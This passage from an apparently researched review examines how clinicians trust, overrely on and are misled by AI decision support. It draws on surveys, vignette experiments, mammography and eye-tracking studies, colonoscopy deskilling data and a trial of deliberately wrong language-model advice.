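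The clinician may not reason from the figures at all. Lee and See describe trust as an interplay of analytic, analogical and affective processes. She might calculate from the 95% (analytic), assume that the software resembles the ECG program whose false alarms she already ignores (analogical), or be annoyed by a false alarm at four in the morning (affective).

Situational trust starts to matter on the physician's first night shift. She sees a young man with mild chest pain and a woman whose oxygen level is falling after a car crash. She uses the same software for both, but may be much less willing to rely on it for the woman. Her trust also depends on how well she thinks she reads X-rays. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of doctors examining the oesophagus, experts stayed more confident than non-experts regardless of the AI's accuracy.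 Participants disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases.

By the hundredth X-ray, she has experience of her own, but if 4 of the 100 patients had a collapsed lung, she has seen only four tests of the software's sensitivity. Software with a sensitivity of 95% would catch all four with a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81%. With a sensitivity of 75%, the probability would still be 0.75⁴, or 32%, so a perfect record would not rule out software that misses a quarter of collapsed lungs. She would also hear of a miss only if somebody else discovered it. She can learn much more about false alarms from the other 96 patients. At a specificity of 90%, the software would have wrongly flagged about ten of them, so she could learn from experience to doubt its flags while learning almost nothing about its all-clears.

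A clinician's trust should fall if the software gets worse. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" to mean how closely trust follows such changes.

Evidence on which basis of trust matters most comes from quite different settings. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people supervise a simulated industrial process and found that participants' trust ratings depended mainly on performance, meaning how competent they thought the automation was. Process seemed to matter more to the physicians who tried out a decision support system in *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022). They often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the reasons for a recommendation.

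### Sicker patients, less trust

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Most worked in intensive care or emergency medicine, and 22 had used AI in their clinical work. The survey asked how far they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient:

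| Patient | Clinicians who would trust AI somewhat or strongly |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| In the emergency department, cause not yet clear | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |

Respondents trusted AI significantly more for stable patients than for each of the other groups, and trust did not differ significantly among those other groups. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, this is situational trust. The questions were about AI in general, so respondents had no accuracy figures to consider. They may think AI makes more mistakes with very sick patients, or they may expect the same accuracy for all patients and find it insufficient when a mistake could kill. Darla and colleagues favour an explanation close to the second, that clinicians want more human judgement in high-acuity decisions.

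Part of the same study complicates this. Five of the interviewees, all physicians or advanced practice providers, worked through the case of a man in septic shock. They were sceptical of AI for the first, routine steps, such as initial fluids, but more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug should raise his blood pressure. Clinicians may want AI more for harder decisions even though they trust it less as the danger rises, but five people are too few to establish this.

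Darla and colleagues propose testing an approach in which hospitals introduce AI for less acute problems first, then extend it to more acute ones once clinicians trust it. The risk is that clinicians who learn to trust the software with stable patients will also trust it with critically ill ones, for whom it may be less accurate.

In the survey, 79% of clinicians agreed that overreliance on AI poses risks to patient outcomes. This finding is less informative than it sounds, because "overreliance" already implies that something has gone wrong. It also doesn't show that respondents expected to overrely on AI themselves. One intensive care physician worried about "people treating what AI says as golden", which seems to be a worry about others.

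Of the 57 clinicians, 36 (63%) agreed that AI makes care more efficient, and 27 (47%) agreed that it provides reliable insights. So at least nine expected efficiency but did not agree that the insights are reliable. Still, answers to the six questions about AI's benefits, including these two, were strongly correlated, so clinicians who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other.

Eight of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that did not mention AI to one that did, and an intensive care physician said that people were tired of the term. Darla and colleagues interpret this as learned trust, which is shaped by earlier technology. The alerts were mock-ups, and each pair differed in several design features, so the word "AI" may not explain the whole preference. In the survey, clinicians who had used AI at work were no more likely than the others to trust it for stable patients,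 but so few had used it that the survey could easily have missed a difference.

### From one case to the next

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tracked trust over 21 short written cases, whereas a survey measures it at one moment. The 68 participants, 59 nurses and 9 physicians, came from a paid online panel. For each case, they read an AI diagnosis and recommendation and accepted or rejected it. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these ratings. Participants then learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost 10 points.

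The researchers deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. They used two sets of cases, each beginning with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones. In one set, average trust rose from 5.04 on the first case to 5.38 on the fourth, then dropped to 3.56 on the fifth, the first with a wrong recommendation. In the other set, it was 4.80 on the first case and 3.54 on the fifth.

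Participants gave their ratings before learning that the fifth recommendation was the first wrong one, so this drop was not a reaction to discovering the error. Something about the case or the advice must already have looked doubtful to them. Across all cases, after statistical adjustment, participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than correct ones. Choudhury and colleagues did not randomise which cases received wrong advice, so part of this difference may come from the cases themselves.

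Participants who had scored the previous recommendation one point higher also tended to score the current one 0.27 points higher, even after adjustment for whether the current one was correct. The AI's recent record may have influenced them, or some people may give higher ratings than others. Over the whole sequence, trust declined by about 0.06 points per case in one set and stayed flat in the other. The sets differed in their cases, in the order of errors later in the sequence and in whether participants had a 45-second limit, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference in trust.

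Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They rejected 16% of the correct ones, counting as rejections 50 cases where time ran out before they chose. Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

This AI performed unusually poorly, and its users received prompt, explicit feedback that few clinicians get. The 50% figure also doesn't measure overreliance, because participants gave no diagnosis of their own and nurses don't usually diagnose such cases.

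Other studies have found sharper reactions to errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies published from 2015 to 2025, describes clinicians' trust collapsing after they saw an AI make mistakes, even when its performance stayed within expected bounds. The review cites two studies for this, one of them a physical simulation of intensive care, so it is too early to treat collapse as the normal response.

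When trust does collapse, giving up on the system can be a mistake. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one error in its first ten cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A physician who gives up on it after that error has learned almost nothing new about its accuracy, but she loses its help in the 95% of cases where it would have been right. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, 53 of the 68 participants still accepted a correct recommendation on the seventeenth case, after at least seven wrong ones.

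### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested the common assumption that using a system corrects clinicians' excessive trust in it. In two online experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, half of whom an AI had labelled "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

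The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

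Vinas and colleagues report how often physicians gave the drug. From this one can work out roughly what an average physician saw:

| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Treated patients | 27 | 17 | 23 | 11 |
| Treated and recovered | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
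| Untreated patients | 3 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Untreated and recovered | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a drug with no effect worked.

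The table suggests how following the AI can make it look right. Physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw more of those patients take it and recover (19 against 12 in the first experiment, 16 against 8 in the second). Someone who remembered the successes would conclude that the label was accurate. Comparing recovery rates would show that it was not, since about 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups in the first experiment (19 of 27 and 12 of 17). Judging the drug itself also required a comparison with untreated patients, and in that experiment a physician who followed the label left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Physicians' average rating for the "lowly sensitive" group, which had 13 untreated patients, was almost exactly right.

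After treating all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". They gave no rating beforehand, so their opinion may have fallen during the experiment. But on average they still did not consider the AI unreliable, even after seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted its labels. Vinas and colleagues dropped the rating question from the second experiment.

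Clinicians can correct their trust through experience only if they can recognise errors. Choudhury and colleagues' participants could, because the screen showed them when a recommendation was wrong. In the drug experiments, participants could detect a wrong label only from a pattern across many patients, because even a drug that works fails some of the people it suits.

Many diagnostic errors are of this second kind. If a surgeon finds a fracture that the software missed, everyone involved can see the mistake. It is much harder to notice that a risk score underestimates sepsis in older patients. Doctors who believe the score will order fewer tests for these patients and diagnose less sepsis among them, so the records will seem to confirm the score.

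The hypothetical task left out much of what physicians normally use to question an AI. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, saw no medical histories and could only treat or not treat. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues think most of them probably assumed it had. Deferring to it at first was therefore reasonable, but their effectiveness ratings at the end are harder to defend, because by then they had seen which patients recovered. In a real clinic, a label that conflicted with what they knew about a disease might have made them suspicious much sooner.

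On the other hand, the task made learning easier than it usually is. Physicians saw every outcome immediately and with certainty, even for patients they had not treated, whereas cancers missed at screening are found only later. The results are therefore strong evidence against assuming that ordinary experience will correct trust by itself, but they do not show how often physicians fail to learn in practice.

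The experiments also can't show that labels have more influence when they come from an AI, because no group received the same labels from another source. In an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same errors with labels that the instructions did not explicitly attribute to an AI.

### What a trust questionnaire can predict

In the first drug experiment, physicians who rated the AI's classification as reliable followed it about as closely as those who rated it unreliable, favouring "highly sensitive" patients to a similar extent. General attitudes to AI, measured with a 20-item questionnaire, also made no clear difference. With about a hundred physicians, the experiment could have missed a weak connection, though probably not a strong one. The physicians also rated the AI only after the last patient, so their answers may not reflect the trust they had while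 deciding. Vinas and colleagues suggest that implicit attitudes, which they did not measure, might have guided behaviour instead.

Choudhury and colleagues correctly conclude from their pilot that lower trust in wrong advice does not ensure that people reject it. But their results don't show that trust and behaviour were unconnected, since participants trusted wrong recommendations less and also accepted fewer of them (50%, against 84% of the correct ones). On the fifth case, average trust was about 3.5 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted the advice. This is roughly what one would expect if people accept a recommendation whenever their trust in it is above the midpoint. Because the choice is yes or no, people whose trust differs only slightly can then make opposite decisions.

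The pilot did not test whether a participant's own rating of a recommendation predicted their decision on it. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because participants decided before rating and may have fitted the rating to the decision. One of the three ratings also measured how likely they were to act on the advice, which is more an intention than an attitude.

Participants' answers to the same three questions about AI in general, given before the first case, were worse predictors. They had no clear association with how much participants later trusted individual recommendations. How much participants said they would like to use AI in their practice was a better predictor. Each extra point on that five-point question was associated with 0.39 points more trust per case.

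Most research on trust in clinical AI still measures it by asking people about it. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 used questionnaires or similar self-reports and 17 recorded behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI. Only 6 measured whether trust or reliance matched the AI's correctness. Strong and colleagues consider the measures too varied to establish how much stated trust differs from actual reliance, or in which direction. In 28 of the 57 studies, clinicians reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, but these reports don't show that they relied on it more appropriately.

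Surveys are useful for finding out what clinicians believe and want. All 57 of Darla and colleagues' respondents, for instance, rated transparency as important or very important. But self-reports don't establish whether clinicians who report little trust actually check more. One nurse in the interviews said, "I only trust AI 50%", and described still going through the reasoning independently, but confirming this would require watching the nurse at work.

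The same limit applies to the suspected chain from expected efficiency to missed errors. If a survey found that clinicians who expect AI to save time also trust it more, this would support a link between expectation and trust, but it wouldn't show whether trust reduces checking. To test that, researchers would have to ask clinicians how much they trust a particular output before they decide, then record what they do, such as whether they open the full scan and how long they look at it.

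## Reading medical images when the AI is wrong or absent

Medical images suit experiments in which software gives wrong advice, because a biopsy or later scan can establish what an image showed and the same radiologist can read it with and without the software. These experiments record the diagnosis and sometimes where the reader looked, so they provide evidence mainly about the last two steps in the suspected chain, less checking and missed errors.

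### Computer marks on mammograms

Long before deep learning, radiologists had computer-aided detection (CAD), software that helps them find tumours by marking possible masses and calcium deposits on mammograms. The first commercial system received US approval in 1998, Medicare began to pay for CAD, and by 2010 American radiologists used it for about 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. On test sets with many cancers, the software alone was more sensitive than radiologists. But large registry studies found no significant improvement in screening accuracy after clinics adopted it, probably because the software made one or two false marks per case.

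Radiologists who see false marks from detection software on most normal mammograms will learn to dismiss them, but they may also treat the absence of a mark as evidence that there is no cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 readers to decide which of 60 women to recall, with CAD output available for each. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose cases so that the output was wrong for half of those cancers. The results were unexpected, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD. Average sensitivity was lower in the group with CAD, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of readers.

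Another reader study, reported by the medical magazine Patient Care, found the same pattern. It compared readings of cancers that came to light within a year:

| | Found without CAD | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Cancers it did not mark | 37.4% | 30.1% |

The CAD marks barely helped readers find the cancers they pointed to, and readers with CAD found about a fifth fewer of the unmarked cancers. The unmarked cancers were also much harder for people to find. Readers missed about 70 of every 100 with CAD and would have missed about 63 without it, so overreliance can account for only about 7 of those 70 misses.

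Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed data from 50 readers and 180 mammograms and found that CAD helped the weaker readers and hindered the stronger ones. Reporting only the average effect might have made CAD seem to do very little.

None of these comparisons shows an individual reader abandoning a correct answer. Goddard and colleagues focused on this in their 2012 review of automation bias, measuring how often wrong advice led people to change a correct judgement.

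### Wrong categories from a simulated AI

Users of computer-aided detection (CAD) had good reason to doubt its marks, but the system tested in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) at first seemed reliable. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for describing findings and deciding on the next step. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually simulated by the researchers. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

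The results in the table come from the paper. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and the years of experience come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
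|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. The more experienced radiologists did better when it was wrong, but even the very experienced group got more than half of those ratings wrong.

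In the study, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice. That gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, wrong advice lowered it by 20 points and right advice raised it by 40. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer, because the rating may be only one step off on the scale.

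The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the ten correct suggestions at the start served to make the system credible. They were also real evidence of its accuracy, because a system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the next 40 mammograms, has only a 3% chance of being right ten times in a row (0.7¹⁰). Radiologists who recognised those suggestions as correct therefore had reason to trust the system more than it later deserved, and the fact that they followed its later mistakes isn't good evidence that they were credulous.

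Radiologists also read faster as the experiment went on. They may have been checking less, or getting used to the screen. The experiment had no group that read the same mammograms unaided, so the reading times can't show which explanation is right.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

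False alarms clearly misled the beginners. But the experiment had only nine readers, split into three groups, which is too few to show that experience protects readers completely, and the mammography results suggest it doesn't.

### Where readers look

Eye tracking can partly show how closely a reader examined an image, which these experiments did not measure. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same cases with Lunit, a commercial system that scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and here marked every region scoring 10 or more. The researchers had chosen cases in which the software missed 14 of 40 cancers and marked something in 14 of 20 healthy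 women.

For the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to 5 or 6. Because the same people read the same images both times, this is much more direct evidence of harm than a comparison of wrong advice with right advice. Long experience did not prevent the drop in sensitivity.

False alarms had the opposite effect. Among the 14 healthy women with a misleading mark, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer of them when using the software. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists' scepticism about AI marks is fairly well calibrated. That may be too generous, because a score of 10 on a mark also indicates that the software rated the finding as not very suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions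 influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram carried three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly flagged something for recall without the AI, and two did so with it. The readers may have been following the low scores rather than overruling the marks.

Both results could also be explained by readers becoming more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. All 10 read without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed to such a change. But a fall from 10 cancers to 5 or 6 is large and fits the earlier findings on unmarked cancers.

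AI errors had smaller effects on readers' eye movements. When the software had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. When it had raised a false alarm, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Taib and colleagues interpret the first difference as reduced search effort and the second as a quicker, more superficial review of the false marks. Correct AI output did not change how readers fixated.

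These changes amount to about 6% and 4%, while sensitivity on the missed cancers fell by nearly half. A small drop in searching could matter a great deal if the neglected spot contained the tumour. Readers may also have looked straight at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Researchers who study image reading call the first a search error and the second a decision error. An average fixation rate can't show which occurred, but the difference matters for the third link in the chain, because a reader who makes a search error has checked too little, while one who makes a decision error may have looked as carefully as ever and then given too much weight to the absence of a mark.

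A narrower search can also be an improvement. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists who read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
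| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

With AI, the radiologists' area under the curve improved significantly. This measure is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than one without. The separate changes in sensitivity and specificity could have been due to chance. In this experiment, radiologists using AI looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the lesions, but they did not finish sooner.

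In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists searched less of the image and were more accurate. Both findings make sense if AI directs attention towards some regions and away from others, which helps when the cancer is in a marked region but hurts when it is elsewhere. The study's averages combine correct and incorrect AI output, so an overall gain could hide a loss on the cancers that the AI missed. Less searching is therefore a poor measure of overreliance unless researchers also know whether the AI was right.

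Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. She acknowledged that overreliance could lead to missed cancers, but considered the risk of AI errors relatively low because AI can match radiologists' performance. That is reasonable as a claim about how often the software errs, but it doesn't address what happens when it does. Equal performance also doesn't mean that software and radiologists miss the same cancers. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the typical reader could find 10 of the 14 cancers that the software missed.

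### The same advice from a human

Trust in AI may not be the explanation. If it were, physicians should be less easily misled by the same wrong advice when they think it comes from a source they trust less.

In *Do as AI say*, 265 physicians each saw eight chest X-rays with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six of the cases and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The physicians rated the quality of the advice and gave their own diagnosis.

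The 138 radiologists made the right diagnosis about 40 percentage points more often with correct advice than with wrong advice. For the 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, the difference was about 38 points. Believing that the advice came from an AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy, although it led the radiologists to rate the advice lower.

This counts against any explanation that relies on special trust in machines. The researchers instead suggest anchoring and confirmation bias, which can affect physicians whether a person or a machine proposed the diagnosis. The advice had an especially large influence on two cases involving areas where physicians often overlook problems on X-rays: behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. Physicians may have relied on the advice most in these cases because they could learn less from inspecting the images themselves.

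Trust could still have played a part. Most physicians would trust an experienced radiologist, so participants might have trusted the AI and the radiologist for different reasons and followed both. Nobody received advice from a source they had reason to distrust. The researchers also note that the gap in quality ratings may have been too small to affect decisions. Some of the wrong diagnoses would have occurred without any advice, but the study had no group without advice to show how many.

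A mark on an image may do harm even when the radiologist doesn't trust it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, point out that conspicuous CAD marks capture attention and cover part of the breast tissue. A bright box will still draw the eyes of a radiologist who thinks the software is worthless, leaving her less attention for the rest of the image. Hiding the marks until she has finished her own search would help, but persuading her to trust the software less might not.

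The chest X-ray experiment also sorted physicians by how they responded to wrong advice. It classed 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians as "susceptible", meaning that they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. That sounds like a group a hospital might want to identify and retrain. But each physician received only two pieces of wrong advice, so "every time" means twice. One can work out how many would fall into each group if all the physicians in a specialty had the same chance of being wrong each time:

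| | Wrong both times | Wrong once | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, observed | 27.5% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Radiologists, if all were equally susceptible | 24.6% | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Other physicians, observed | 41.7% | 41.0% | 17.3% |
| Other physicians, if all were equally susceptible | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

The observed shares are close to what chance alone would produce. Physicians probably differ somewhat, but many of those classed as susceptible may just have been unlucky with their two cases. This could also be why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted susceptibility.

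### When the AI is taken away

Months of reading with AI could also change how well clinicians read images without it. This matters for overreliance because a clinician who can no longer find a lesion unaided can't tell when the software has missed it.

The evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI software draws a box around suspected polyps on the live video. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after, figures that *Augmentation or erosion?* also cites.

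This was an observational study, so the patients before and after may have differed in how likely they were to have adenomas. The doctors were also using AI for some of their other patients at the time. If they tended to use it for patients who seemed likely to have polyps, the examinations without AI would have yielded fewer adenomas even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. Or the doctors may have got used to waiting for the box to appear, and searched less actively without it. Such a habit might disappear faster than a lost skill would return.

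Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Those with fewer than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies counted as inexperienced. Over 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

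| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, so the study found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the Norwegian study, the 95% confidence interval for the change in experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall in the odds would lower the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. So the study found no decline, but it can't rule out one almost as large as the six-point decline in the Polish study. Averages may also hide individual changes. Three of the experienced doctors improved between the first and last phases, and three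 got worse.

The inexperienced doctors' results are hard to interpret for a different reason. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they would normally have improved with practice in that time. A harmful effect of AI could have cancelled out some of that improvement and made the totals look like no change. Some of these doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14. The AI had not measurably helped the experienced doctors, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything.

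Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the Polish decline is real, it might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. It would still be a problem for a clinic that keeps its AI and has an occasional outage.

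A loss of skill would also distort measurements of overreliance, which count only the errors that clinicians would have avoided on their own. Suppose a doctor used to find 10 of the 14 cancers that the software misses, and now finds 6 with or without it. An experiment comparing her current readings with and without AI would show no overreliance. She would miss four more of these cancers than before, but researchers would attribute the misses to her limited ability. To detect the loss of skill, they would have to compare her current performance with her performance before the AI arrived.

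### From the test set to the clinic

All these experiments showed clinicians many errors. The advice was wrong for 25% of the chest X-rays and 30% of the mammograms with suggested categories, and Lunit's output was wrong for 47% of the cases in the eye-tracking experiment. Disease is also far more common in test sets than in screening clinics. As in the earlier example of the clinician with 100 cases, these choices inflate the total number of errors, and they may also affect how clinicians respond to each one.

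In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms, so their overall accuracy was about 62% (0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%). If the advice had been wrong for only 5% and they had responded to each suggestion as before, their accuracy would have been about 77%.

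In the earlier screening example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software flags 51 of the cancers and misses 9. If readers find 71% of those 9 alone but only 39% with the software, they miss about 3 more cancers per 10,000 women when they use it. They would make up for this by finding 3 more of the 51 flagged cancers than they would alone, an improvement of about 6 percentage points. So a screening programme could find more cancers overall even if readers found far fewer of those the software misses. The example assumes a single reader and takes its percentages from a test with 14 selected cancers, so the real balance could be quite different.

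Experimental findings about how clinicians respond to each error are harder to apply to the clinic. A reader who notices that software is wrong about nearly half the cases will probably start to discount it, so the experiment would understate how much she would rely on a better system. Test sets with many cancers also keep readers alert. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that false-negative errors rise as the prevalence of disease falls. In a clinic where cancer is rare and the software is nearly always right, a radiologist might be more likely to accept a given false all-clear than in an experiment, although she would see far fewer of them.

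Other features of experiments probably exaggerate the effect. No patient suffers if a participant is careless, and some participants are using unfamiliar software. The readers Taib and colleagues tested knew mammography well but had little experience reading with AI. In practice, if someone told them about the cancers the software missed, they might learn which kinds it tends to miss.

A clinic can also unintentionally come to resemble the laboratory if an update to the software or the mammography machine sharply raises the AI's error rate. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial accompanied the eye-tracking paper, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI performance might not notice a change after such an update. They could then go on trusting the system as much as before. According to Hall, she recommends that each hospital regularly test its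 system on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

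## Physicians and wrong advice from language models

A radiologist can check a box that AI software has drawn on a mammogram by looking at the tissue inside it. A language model's advice takes more work to check because it is usually an argument. Suppose a man has been tired for months and his blood tests show low sodium. A language model suggests an underactive thyroid, and its well-written explanation correctly says that this would account for his tiredness, low sodium and constipation. But it leaves out his weight loss, high potassium and darkened palm creases, which together point to Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands.

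If the model had misquoted a blood result, his physician could catch the error by checking the record. To notice what the model left out, she has to review the case and work out which disease explains all the findings, which is nearly the same as making the diagnosis herself. Still, she can test the claims in the model's paragraph, whereas she couldn't tell from a bare risk score of 0.8 whether the potassium had affected it.

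### A trial with planted errors

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model. NEJM AI published it in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the participants were 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

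Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 physicians and put errors into three of the six for the other 22. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

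| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The reasoning score depends mostly on the top diagnosis, so the two rows of the table largely measure the same result. Under the registered scoring, the best top diagnosis earned 18 points per case and a reasonable alternative earned 9. Each plausible diagnosis on the list earned 1 point, as did each correct finding for or against it. An earlier plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave only 2 points for the best top diagnosis.

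The adjusted differences are larger than the raw ones, which implies that the group with flawed advice had an advantage in whatever the statistical model adjusted for. If this group would have scored 2.4 points higher than the control group with the same advice, but instead scored 11.6 points lower, then the wrong advice reduced its score by 14.0 points. A lead of 2.4 points can easily arise by chance despite random assignment, because each group had only 22 physicians.

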